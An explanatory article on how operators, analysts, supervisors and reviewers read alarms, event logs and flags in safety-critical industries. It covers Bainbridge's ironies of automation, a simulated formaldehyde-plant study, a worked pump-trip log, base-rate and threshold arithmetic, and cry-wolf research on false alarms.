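# Training people to read the outputs of automated systems in safety-critical work

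## Machine outputs and the people who read them

Pipelines, power stations, chemical plants, railways and hospitals depend on automated systems that measure a process, control much of it and report to a person. The report may be an alarm, a line in a log, a curve on a screen, a number or a paragraph of text. Somebody has to decide what each of these outputs means and what to do about it. By 1950, psychologists were studying how well people monitor such outputs, and US law now sets out how people who do this work in nuclear power must train.

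People who must act on alarms, logs or flags may need training in how to read them, even if they know their job well. Experience is enough for many alarms. A pipeline controller with ten years at the desk, for example, knows what a sudden loss of pressure means. But the most important outputs often concern rare conditions that their readers have never met at work and so have had no chance to learn about on the job.

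### What the machine shows

An alarm is a signal that a measured or calculated value has crossed a set limit and that someone should respond. Definitions differ on whether a response must be needed. For US pipelines, the Code of Federal Regulations defines an alarm as a sound or visible signal that equipment or processes are "outside operator-defined, safety-related parameters", and doesn't mention a response. Two industrial standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, add that the condition must require a timely response. The consultancy exida quotes both standards in *When is an alarm not an alarm*, and partly attributes overloaded alarm systems to screens that use the alarm list to show everything an operator might need to know.

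In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) put 92 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, at the controls of a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and a low-pressure alarm follows. The participant then has to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand before air gets into the tank or the plant shuts down.

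Some alarms are based on a calculation instead of a single reading. Pipeline companies, for example, run leak-detection software, which the Code of Federal Regulations describes as a tool that alerts staff to an anomaly that "may be indicative of a commodity release". The person reading the alert has to judge whether there is a leak, and even someone who knows pipelines thoroughly may have little idea what else could have triggered the alert.

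An event log is the time-stamped record of alarms, commands and state changes. IEC 62682 (2022), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on alarm systems, lists the log as one of an alarm system's functions, along with a historian, a database of past alarms. In the formaldehyde simulator, the log has a column for each alarm, and the value changes from 0 to 1 when the alarm comes on. Amazu and colleagues used records like these to work out when each participant switched a valve to manual and how many displays they opened. Real process plants store similar records of manual interventions, but hardly anyone analyses them.

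A trend is a value plotted over time. In the same methanol tank, pressure falls gradually once the nitrogen stops and the pump keeps running, so a person watching the curve can see trouble before the pressure reaches the alarm limit. This only works if the curve moves. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an automatic controller counteracts any change in the variable it controls, and so can "camouflage" a developing fault until the fault is too large for it to correct. A flat line may mean that the process is healthy, or that the controller is making larger and larger corrections to hold a faulty process steady.

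A score is a number that represents how likely or how serious something is. Amazu and colleagues also built a statistical model that used records of the participants' behaviour to estimate the probability that a person would fail to bring the simulated plant back under control. With a cut-off at 50%, and averaged over many test runs, the model correctly predicted about 18 of every 23 failures and missed 5. It also wrongly marked 3 or 4 of the 59 successes as failures. A cut-off like this turns a score into a flag, which marks an item for a person to review. AI monitors put similar flags on the behaviour of other AI systems.

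Written explanations are older than language models. Bainbridge cites a 1981 list of the kinds of advice a computer could offer, which came from work on how airline crews detect system failures. It covers the underlying cause, the relative importance of a problem, the alternative actions available and how to carry them out. She had doubts about all of it, because people who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out the sequence for themselves, and they get no practice at working anything out.

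### Who reads it, and how fast

The frontline operator runs the process and can act on it at once. In a pipeline control room this person is the controller, while pipeline law uses "operator" to mean the company. Controllers work through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, which brings field readings to a screen and lets them operate distant equipment. According to *Pipeline Safety*, a notice in the Federal Register (2009), they see field data and sometimes trends, history and alarm information. They may operate equipment themselves or alert others to act. The role depends on responsibility for the response. *FAQs Control Room Management* (2018), from the pipeline regulator PHMSA, confirms that somebody who watches the screens and directs a field technician to work a valve still counts as a controller.

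Frontline operators have minutes to decide what to do. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, cite EEMUA 191, an industry guideline on alarm systems, which allows for six high-priority alarms an hour, or about ten minutes each. As an exceptional minimum, they give the two minutes that the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took to decide what to do after losing all engine power to a bird strike. Those pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit layout. The two figures give the right order of magnitude, though neither measures how long operators in general need. The *Control room management* section of the US Code of Federal Regulations also requires pipeline companies to check at least once a year that their controllers have enough time to analyse incoming alarms and react to them.

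An analyst interprets outputs for other people and usually doesn't run the process. The shift technical advisor at a nuclear plant has a similar role. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists this position separately from the shift supervisor and the operators among the staff a plant must train. At the pipeline company Enbridge in 2010, controllers relied on an analyst to interpret leak alarms. An analyst may see more than the controller does, such as the inner workings of a leak model, but has only as long to interpret it as the operator can wait. An operator who can't check the analyst's advice will probably follow it, even though the analyst's role is formally only advisory.

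Supervisors direct the people at the controls and can overrule them. The US nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* call this person a senior operator and license the role separately. The senior operator's written exam covers everything an ordinary operator must know, plus topics such as assessing the state of the plant and choosing the right procedure in an emergency. Pipeline companies must define the roles and qualifications of anyone with authority to "direct or supersede" a controller's technical actions. Supervisors often join an event late, and one who picks up the phone in the middle of an alarm has no time beforehand to get a feel for what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to do this.

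A reviewer examines recorded or flagged outputs after the event and decides whether they mattered. The reviewer can't stop the event, but has days or weeks to compare the log, the trends and the staff's own accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations requires pipeline companies to check at least once a calendar month for safety-related points that have produced false alarms or had their alarms inhibited. After a reportable accident, the companies must determine whether control-room actions contributed, correct any deficiencies and include the lessons in training.

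People reviewing an incident already know the outcome, so an ambiguous output looks clear to them. Johnsen and Park complain that investigations often stop at "human error," and they want investigators to reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it before judging their actions.

Any of these readers may be looking at a wrong output. A false alarm is an alarm or flag that appears when the condition it stands for is absent. The base rate is how often the dangerous condition occurs among all the cases a system monitors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it against other evidence. Experience with the job should give some protection against automation bias, since an experienced person has other evidence to check against, but people may lose that experience once the work is automated.

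### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation tends to destroy the experience it relies on. In her account, the designer regards people as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes taking over when something goes wrong. A process that needs a human to take over is probably misbehaving in some unusual way, so the person who steps in should be more skilled and less busy than average.

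Automation tends to erode operators' manual skill. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process from one steady level to another smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. This physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine do the work may have become a novice again. Novices at the controls also have more trouble reading the instruments, because a swinging value could mean either a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

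Knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of monitors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that it is difficult for an operator to watch an automated system and call for help when needed. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm has failed. Making operators write down readings at intervals doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem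 is that if the computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than a person would, it is hard to see what standard the person should judge them by.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. The view that doing the job is enough training has more merit where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of experience of thinking about the process as part of normal work.

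Bainbridge's paper is short, relies on other people's studies and doesn't compare trained with untrained readers. The formaldehyde experiment offers a partial check, since its participants knew the chemistry and many had some idea of how control rooms work. Amazu and colleagues put the probability of success on the simplest fault at 0.98 or 0.99 in all four groups, each of which had different support tools. In the hardest scenario, which included an alarm flood (alarms arriving faster than a person can deal with them), the probability fell to between 0.22 and 0.52. Bainbridge would predict this pattern, but the participants were volunteers with an average age of 25, and the scenarios differed in more than their alarms. The group that did best in the hardest scenario had a prioritised alarm list and paper procedures, but no more training than the others. Job knowledge was enough for the simplest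 fault but often not for the hardest scenario, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap training would have closed.

### What counts as training

Formal training means instruction with stated objectives, practice and a test of performance. In US nuclear law, this takes the form of a "systems approach to training". The Code of Federal Regulations requires the plant to analyse the job, derive learning objectives from that analysis, build the training around them and test whether trainees have mastered them. The plant must then revise the training based on how trainees perform on the job. The licence test explicitly covers reading outputs. Examiners may test whether candidates can identify annunciators (panel alarm signals) and explain the significance of instrument readings. Candidates take the test partly on a walk through the plant and partly on a simulator or, with approval, the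 plant itself.

Bainbridge describes operators who work out for themselves, on the job, how to control a plant. They form ideas about how the process might behave, derive strategies from them and try the strategies out. This can produce very good operators, but it depends on feedback, and they get almost none about a condition that occurs once in twenty years.

A briefing or a manual gives people information without practice. Bainbridge expected that, without practical exercises, people would understand little of what they heard in a classroom and would remember little of it, because nothing would tie it to the task. Written procedures can't cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then "put them in the system to provide intelligence".

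Briefings are still useful in some cases. For pipeline configurations that occur only occasionally, the Code of Federal Regulations requires only that controllers have a chance to review the relevant procedures beforehand. Training to recognise abnormal conditions must use either a computer simulator or a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario without a computer.

The kind of practice people need depends on the faults they have to recognise. Bainbridge held that simple pictures of a control panel are adequate for faults that show in the panel's settled state, if there is time to wait for it to settle. Faults that show in how the readings change over time need a simulator that reproduces those changes. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to build general strategies for diagnosis, partly by surprising trainees with rare events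 that only the trainer knows about.

All of this fades, so trained people requalify by repeatedly showing that they can still do the task. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, US reactor operators go through a requalification programme lasting no more than 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination, and they take an operating test every year. To keep a licence active, they must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before returning to duty. The shift requirement alone would do little about Bainbridge's problem, since an operator could meet it with seven uneventful shifts. In the annual test, operators have to show they can still handle situations that don't arise on those shifts.

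## What a person must know to read an alarm or an event log

Reading an alarm takes six steps. The reader decodes the entry, places it in time, and works out what the sensor measures and what can only be inferred from it. The reader then checks that any calculation behind the alarm still applies, compares the possible explanations with how the process behaves, and chooses a response. Experienced operators do most of this without noticing, so the steps are easier to see in a misleading log.

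The log below is invented. It records a pump trip, an automatic shutdown by a protective system. Pump P-7 draws cooling water from a tank through a strainer (a coarse filter) and pushes it through a heat exchanger. A controller stops the pump if its inlet pressure falls too low, because running short of water would damage it. A separate device, the motor relay, makes an entry whenever the pump's circuit breaker opens, whatever the reason.

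| Line | Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:41:56 | Motor relay | P-7 breaker OPEN |
| 2 | 10:42:00 | Controller | P-7 STOPPED |
| 3 | 10:42:00 | Controller | PAL-7 inlet pressure low: ALARM |
| 4 | 10:42:01 | Controller | FAL-7 outlet flow low: ALARM |
| 5 | 10:42:09 | Controller | PAL-7 inlet pressure low: CLEARED |

A blocked strainer has caused a pump to trip. Someone reading straight down the event log sees a breaker open, the pump stop, pressure and flow fall, and the pressure recover nine seconds later. They may conclude that an electrical fault stopped the pump and that the low pressure was a side effect that has now passed. If they then reset the breaker and restart the pump, it will trip again because the strainer is still blocked.

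### Decoding the entry and placing it in time

The tags are abbreviations. PAL-7 is the low-pressure alarm on pump 7, and FAL-7 is the low-flow alarm. The simulated formaldehyde plant in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) has 80 alarms with similar tags, such as PAL01 for low pressure in the methanol tank. Each line of its alarm list shows the tag, plant section, activation time and current state, with boxes for silencing and acknowledging the alarm. Acknowledging an alarm records that somebody has seen it but changes nothing in the plant.

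People sometimes decode alarms incorrectly. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, a second account of the formaldehyde experiment, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that participants sometimes opened the wrong procedure because they had misidentified the alarm's name. The plant's procedures are organised by alarm, so a person who misreads a tag gets the instructions for a different fault.

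Timing is harder to read, because the controller in the invented log reads all its inputs once a second, in a pass called a scan, and gives everything it finds in that scan the same time stamp. It then writes the entries in the order of its input list. Lines 2 and 3 come from one scan, so their order on the page doesn't show which event happened first, and the pressure may well have fallen before the pump stopped.

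Line 1 comes from the relay, which has its own clock. The controller detects that the pump has stopped through a contact on the same breaker, so lines 1 and 2 record the same event, and the controller should have registered it within a second. The timestamps are four seconds apart, so the relay's clock must be about three seconds behind the controller's. Once the reader corrects for that, nothing in the log shows that the breaker opened before the pressure dropped.

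To place an entry in time, a person must also know how long the process takes to respond. Some procedures in the formaldehyde experiment didn't say exactly how long to wait after an adjustment, and participants who were short of time were tempted to react immediately. According to Amazu and colleagues, people who were unsure of the effect of their actions often decided the actions weren't working and switched to other steps, some of them wrong. A person who knows that a tank needs two minutes to recover can leave a correct adjustment alone.

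### What the sensor measures

STOPPED in line 2 is inferred from an open breaker. The controller hasn't measured whether the shaft is turning. The inference is safe here because a pump without power will stop. RUNNING would be less reliable, because a pump with a snapped coupling moves no water even when its breaker is closed. Similarly, a valve entry may record only the command to close the valve, or it may record that a switch on the valve confirmed it closed. The two entries can look almost alike.

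Line 5 is the most dangerous entry in the log to misread. CLEARED means only that the inlet pressure is back within its limits. While the pump runs, it pulls water through the strainer, and a blocked strainer causes a large drop in pressure. Once the pump stops, no water flows, so the drop disappears and the inlet pressure rises to the pressure supplied by the water in the tank, even if the strainer is completely clogged. The alarm cleared because the pump stopped, and the blockage is still there.

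Some alarms also depend on assumptions that are no longer true after a trip. The low-flow alarm in line 4 points to a blockage or a leak when the pump is running, but low flow is expected once the pump has stopped. An alarm based on a calculation can be more seriously misleading. For example, software might check for leaks by comparing the flow into a long pipe with the flow out of it. When a pump stops, the flow changes at one end before the other, and a program designed for steady flow may report the difference as a leak. An operator is unlikely to discover this from a screen that shows only the result. Someone has to explain when the calculation is valid and, ideally, show examples of it failing.

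### Comparing explanations and choosing a response

A reader can test an explanation by asking what else would have happened if it were true. If an electrical fault had stopped the pump, the inlet pressure should have risen, because the pump was no longer drawing water. The log shows low pressure instead, so this obvious explanation is probably wrong. A blocked strainer fits every line of the log. The inlet pressure would fall while the pump was still drawing water, the controller would stop the pump, the flow would drop and the inlet pressure would recover.

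A half-closed valve in the same pipe would fit the log equally well, and a loose wire on the pressure sensor might too. The log alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, but the pressure trend can help. If the inlet pressure has drifted down over several days, a clogging strainer is likely. A sudden drop points to the valve or the wire. The reader has to know that this evidence exists and where to find it, and check it before settling on a cause.

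To choose a response, the operator needs facts that the log doesn't contain. Restarting P-7 will probably cause another trip, and overriding the protection could wreck the pump. A standby pump would restore the cooling unless it draws through the same strainer. The operator also needs to know how long the heat exchanger can go without water, because that limits the time for checks. Written procedures help here. A sample procedure in Amazu and colleagues has two steps for troubleshooting, two for control actions and two for evaluating the result, but an operator can use it only after choosing the right alarm to act on.

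Operators would learn some of this on the job. Anyone who has worked with P-7 for long enough knows that strainers clog, and might suspect this one before reading the second line. But experience may not teach them about scan order and clock errors. An operator could believe for a whole career that entries always print in the order in which things happened, because on most days the mistake has no consequences and nobody notices it. Even people who know their plant very well need to be taught this part explicitly, and a handful of logs like the one above would probably be enough.

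### Errors in a simulated control room

The formaldehyde experiment is this section's main recent evidence on how people respond to process alarms. Its several publications describe the same volunteers, so they count as one study. Each session consisted of an hour of training followed by an hour of three fault scenarios.

The volunteers worked in four equal groups. The first had paper procedures and an alarm list with every entry in white. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured red, orange or yellow by priority. The third had coloured alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had both of these and an AI system that detected faults early and suggested a shortened list of steps.

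The simplest fault was the failed pressure control on the methanol tank. In the medium scenario, the main nitrogen supply to the tank failed. The participant had to switch to a slow-starting backup and control the pump's power in the meantime to keep the pressure up. In the hardest scenario, a temperature controller in the heat-recovery section failed, and so did the manual control for the cooling water. The participant couldn't repair this from the control room and had to keep the reactor from overheating until the 18th minute, when the experimenters assumed a field operator would have fixed the cooling.

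Many of the errors Amazu and colleagues recorded involved difficulty finding the alarm that mattered. Some people in the group with white alarms followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was most critical. They went back to the right one after their first attempt failed, but a real plant might not allow a second attempt. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, and none did. The researchers think the number of alarms overwhelmed them. An hour's training may also not have given them enough confidence to ignore an alarm on somebody else's word.

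The AI system's suggestions overlapped with the on-screen procedures, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted. They then tended to stop using the AI system. Others skipped essential steps while using it, or didn't immediately notice that it had made a suggestion. Several participants turned to it only when they realised they had no time to go through the full procedure.

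More practice could plausibly have reduced several of these errors. People can learn tags and how long a tank takes to respond. They can also practise using a list of suggestions alongside a procedure, so that they know beforehand which to follow. Other errors came from the equipment. One participant shut down the whole plant while trying to close a display, because the "close" and "emergency shutdown" buttons were both blue. Training might make this mistake rarer, but changing the colour of one button is cheaper and more reliable.

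Real accidents show a similar mixture. Amazu and colleagues cite the official investigation of the accident at the Buncefield oil depot in England, which found that overlapping displays had obscured some critical alarms. An operator can't apply any of the six steps to an alarm hidden behind another window. At BP's Texas City refinery, which suffered fires and explosions in 2005, investigators found outdated procedures, frequent false alarms and operators who didn't follow procedures correctly. Training could have directly addressed only the last of these, and it would have made little sense to train operators to follow outdated procedures.

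The experiment gives some idea of how much the display matters when training is the same. In the hardest scenario, the group with coloured alarms failed less often than the group with white ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues ran 31 tests on those two groups, and one or two would be expected to reach that level by chance. The result is believable because it fits what participants did, but the statistics alone support it only weakly.

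### What separated success from failure

Amazu and colleagues analysed the records of 87 participants to see what distinguished correct responses from failures. In the two tank scenarios, a participant succeeded if the plant stayed running and the pressure was normal or rising at the end. In the reactor scenario, a participant failed if the temperature reached its highest alarm limit. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network and a logistic regression to the same data, and each model gives a probability of success for every group.

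| Support | Medium scenario: Bayesian network | Medium scenario: logistic regression | Hardest scenario: Bayesian network | Hardest scenario: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White alarms, paper procedures | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Coloured alarms, paper procedures | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Coloured alarms, on-screen procedures, AI system | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

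In the hardest scenario, the group with the AI system ranks third of four in the Bayesian network but first in the logistic regression. The researchers' conclusion that paper procedures work best in very complex situations depends on the Bayesian network. Direct comparisons don't settle which ranking is right, because the failure rates of the last three groups didn't differ significantly in any scenario. The AI system made people faster in the two easier scenarios, and they set off fewer alarms. The group with white alarms and paper procedures ranks last in both models in the medium and hardest scenarios.

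In the Bayesian network, the number of alarms was the recorded variable most closely related to failure, followed by the scenario. Part of that relationship arises because participants who handle a fault badly set off more alarms. A supervisor can use the number of alarms to tell that someone is in trouble, but it does not show that the alarms caused the trouble.

Reaction time, the time a participant took to switch the relevant control between automatic and manual, didn't predict the outcome in either model. A longer response time went with fewer failures, but this isn't evidence that operators should respond slowly. In the hardest scenario, "response time" meant the time of the last adjustment before the temperature shot up, so a longer one was a sign that the participant had kept the reactor stable for longer.

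Opening more displays was also associated with fewer failures in the logistic regression, with the other measures held constant. This fits the idea that good readers check one output against others before they act. But the same researchers observed that people with white alarms opened more displays than they needed because they didn't know what was critical. Training people simply to open more displays would therefore make little sense, since a person may open many because they are testing an explanation or because they are lost.

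The researchers also measured situation awareness, meaning how well a person understands what is going on, in two ways. Participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and during each scenario they answered questions about what they had noticed, what they planned to do and what they expected to happen. The self-ratings were the strongest predictor of success when the logistic regression included them, and a high workload rating predicted failure. The selection procedure left out the answers to the live questions, even though these come much closer to testing the six steps. It drops measures that add little to those already in the model, so the answers may still have been related to the outcome. People may also rate themselves lower after a scenario has gone wrong, which would make the self-ratings look more predictive than they are.

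Participants' ratings of their own training and familiarity with the work didn't predict success either. But everyone had the same hour of training on the simulator, so these ratings mostly reflect experience from before the study.

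## Judging whether an alarm is true, and when to act on it anyway

A person can know what an alarm means and exactly what the sensor measures, and still not know whether the alarm is true. Often there's no time to find out for certain, so they have to judge how likely the danger is and how likely it must be to justify acting. That threshold may be so low that even an alarm that is almost certainly false deserves a response.

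### How many alarms are true

Suppose an automated monitor checks 10,000 items, of which 10 are dangerous. Its sensitivity, the share of dangerous items that set off an alarm, is 95%. Its false-positive rate, the share of safe items that set off an alarm, is 5%. On average, the monitor will produce these results:

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |
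| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true, here 9.5 out of 509, or about 1.9%. People easily confuse it with sensitivity, the share of the 10 dangerous items that trigger an alarm, and assume that an alarm from this monitor has a 95% chance of being true. The predictive value is much lower because nearly all of the 509 alarms come from the huge number of safe items.

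The predictive value therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. If 1,000 of the 10,000 items were dangerous, the same monitor would raise 950 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 68% of its alarms would be true. Plant managers who buy a leak detector can't work out its predictive value from the supplier's test results unless they also know how often the plant's pipes leak.

In some systems, the great majority of alarms are false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from hospital patient monitors were false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 alerts about possible conflicts between aircraft, recorded over 11 months in West African upper airspace, and judged all but two to be false.

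Designers often accept false alarms deliberately. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the large number of false alarms in safety-related work to a "fail-safe approach". Designers want to miss as few critical events as possible, so they usually set alarm thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal sets off an alarm.

The more sensitive a monitor is, the stronger the evidence that an item is safe when no alarm sounds. In the worked case, the 9,491 items without an alarm include an expected 0.5 dangerous ones, or about 1 in 19,000. The negative predictive value, the share of items without an alarm that are safe, is therefore above 99.99%.

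### The threshold for acting

Whether to act on an alarm depends on the probability p that the danger is real, the loss C_false from acting when there is no danger, and the loss C_miss from doing nothing when there is.

Someone who acts has a probability of 1 − p of acting for nothing, so the average cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false. The average cost of doing nothing is p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

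(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss causes 1,000 times as much loss as a false alarm, the threshold for responding is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. An alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true is far above that, so acting on it is justified even though it is probably false. Responding to all 509 alarms causes a total loss of 499.5 times C_false, while ignoring them all results in 9.5 misses, a loss of 9,500 times C_false. Responding to them all remains the better policy as long as a miss causes more than about 53 times as much loss as a false alarm.

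The base rate in this example is also 0.1%, so treating every item as dangerous would be just about worthwhile even without a monitor. With the monitor, people can safely leave alone any item that raises no alarm, because it has only about a 0.005% chance of being dangerous, well below the threshold.

C_miss should include only the harm that acting would prevent, so it is smaller if the response will come too late to help much. C_false includes lost production, wear on equipment, and any drop in people's willingness to respond next time that needless responses cause.

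Each possible response has its own threshold for how likely the alarm must be to be true. Looking at a trend takes a few seconds, so almost any alarm justifies it. Shutting down a plant is much more disruptive. If an unnecessary shutdown is a twentieth as bad as a missed danger, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a single alarm with a 1.9% chance of being true doesn't justify a shutdown. The best response is then to look quickly for more evidence, if the process allows time.

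Experience is a poor guide to whether an alarm is worth a response. If 1.9% of alarms are true, about four in ten people who see 50 alarms will never see a true one, and they may conclude that the alarm is always false. But to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms are true, a person would need to see about 3,000 false alarms in a row. People who have mostly seen harmless alarms may remember them accurately and still be wrong to ignore the next one. Only two of the 315 West African conflict alerts were true, or about 0.6%, but controllers should still respond to such alerts if missing a true one is 1,000 times as bad as responding to a false one.

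### Adding a second signal

Odds make it easier to combine evidence. Before any alarm, the odds that an item in the worked case is dangerous are 1:999. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is its rate when the danger is present divided by its rate when the danger is absent. For this monitor, that is 95% divided by 5%, or 19. Multiplying the odds by 19 gives 19:999, which is a probability of 1.9%, as before.

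Suppose a second monitor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The second alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 19 again, to 361:999, which is a probability of about 27%. Counting items gives the same result. Of the 9.5 true alarms from the first monitor, the second would confirm about 9. Of the 499.5 false alarms, it would wrongly confirm about 25. About 9 of the 34 items with two alarms are therefore dangerous. A plant with a shutdown threshold of 4.8% should now shut down.

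Silence from the second monitor is also evidence, because it is 19 times more likely for a safe item than for a dangerous one. It therefore cancels the evidence from the first alarm and returns the odds of danger to 1:999. A reader who counts a second source only when it confirms the first will overestimate the danger.

The multiplication works only if the monitors' errors are independent. If two leak alarms use the same flow meter and it drifts, both may come on without a leak. If the second monitor repeats half of the first's false alarms, about 250 safe items will have two alarms, instead of 25. With the same 9 dangerous items, the probability of danger is then only about 3.5%, below the shutdown threshold. If the second alarm always repeats the first, the probability stays at 1.9%.

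The low-flow alarm in the invented pump log comes on after any pump stop, so it can't help the reader choose between a blocked strainer and an electrical fault. A single fault can set off dozens of such alarms, and their number doesn't make any one explanation more likely.

Two people can also share a source of error. If a controller and an analyst look at the same faulty reading, their agreement is weak evidence. A field technician's report of a gas smell is much better confirmation, because a drifting flow meter can't cause a smell.

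To combine alarms correctly, readers need to know which ones share a sensor, a power supply or a calculation. Most screens don't show this, so a trainer should tell them.

### What false alarms do to people

People who hear too many false alarms may respond slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. False alarms could also affect what people do while a system is silent. The researcher Joachim Meyer therefore distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alarm comes on, from reliance, the tendency to take no action when there is no alarm. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) explains that compliance ought to depend only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value.

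Experiments suggest that people don't fully separate complying with an alarm from relying on its silence. Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens had pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft while an alert helped them watch four gauges for faults. When the alert missed more faults, the pilots relied less on its silence. When it gave more false alarms, they seemed to comply with it less and also rely less on its silence, but the experiment was too insensitive to establish the drop in reliance.

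Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive test with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half the trials, and the student had to press a key at each such failure. One group had no alert and another had a perfect one. In the third group, the alert caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. In the fourth, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

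With the perfect alert, students responded to a failure in 0.41 seconds on average. Students in the false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, longer than the 0.91 seconds students needed with no alert. In the group with missed failures, students responded to the few alerts they got in 0.37 seconds, so misses didn't reduce compliance.

The false-alarm group still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, and the researchers think the delay came from double-checking the gauge. Checking was sensible, since only 40 of their 72 alerts were true, although they still accepted 35% of the false ones. Checking before an alert sounded was harder to justify, because the alert never missed a failure in this group. Yet even in trials with no alert, they controlled the target worse than the group with the perfect alert, apparently because they were still watching the gauge despite knowing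 which error to expect.

Dixon and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Frequent alerts may distract people. People may also check the gauge in advance so they can judge the next alert faster. Or false alarms may damage trust in the whole system because they are easier to notice than failures the system misses.

Wiczorek and colleagues tested whether this last difference mattered. They had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. The students saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat" before each grid and learned after each answer whether they had been right, so both kinds of error were easy to see. Making the green cues less accurate still had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones, but making the red cues less accurate did affect reliance on the green ones. When 75% of the red cues were correct, students showed no reliance on the green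 cues, even though 90% of those were correct.

The students would have done better by following every cue than by combining the cues with their own judgement. Telling people to double-check helps only when they can get good evidence from the check, and these pictures were hard to read.

Results from other experiments are less consistent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false alerts became more common, but they got better at the simulated flying task they were doing at the same time, which may be because ignoring the alerts gave them more time. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warning sounds about road hazards. The same paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates.

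The experiments by Dixon and Wiczorek also differ from most safety-critical work in that danger was present in half of the trials. At that base rate, the monitor with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would be right in 95% of its alarms. The researchers had to make their alerts inaccurate to produce false alarms, whereas even a good monitor will produce many when danger is rare. Rare danger may also cause other problems, since people tend to miss more targets when targets seldom appear.

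### Air traffic controllers and their alerts

Air traffic control gives some evidence from real work. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow, and a minimum safe altitude warning tells the controller that an aircraft may be too low. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned a study of these alerts after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly. The study, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), used automation data and voice recordings covering 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings.

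At en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, controllers didn't respond to 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the altitude warnings. At terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. None of the alerts without a response involved an operational error, so these figures may not reflect a severe cry-wolf effect. When controllers did respond, they had already acted before the alert about two-thirds of the time. Many other alerts were so short that either the controller must have dealt with the problem beforehand or it had resolved itself.

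Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of the conflict alerts were nuisance alerts, which are valid under the system's rules but aren't useful to the controller. A nuisance alert can still be true, as when two aircraft are on converging paths but the controller is already turning one away. The estimate depends heavily on how researchers treat such cases. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gave lower estimates of 62% for en-route conflict alerts and 44% for terminal ones, the same as the shares of alerts that received no response.

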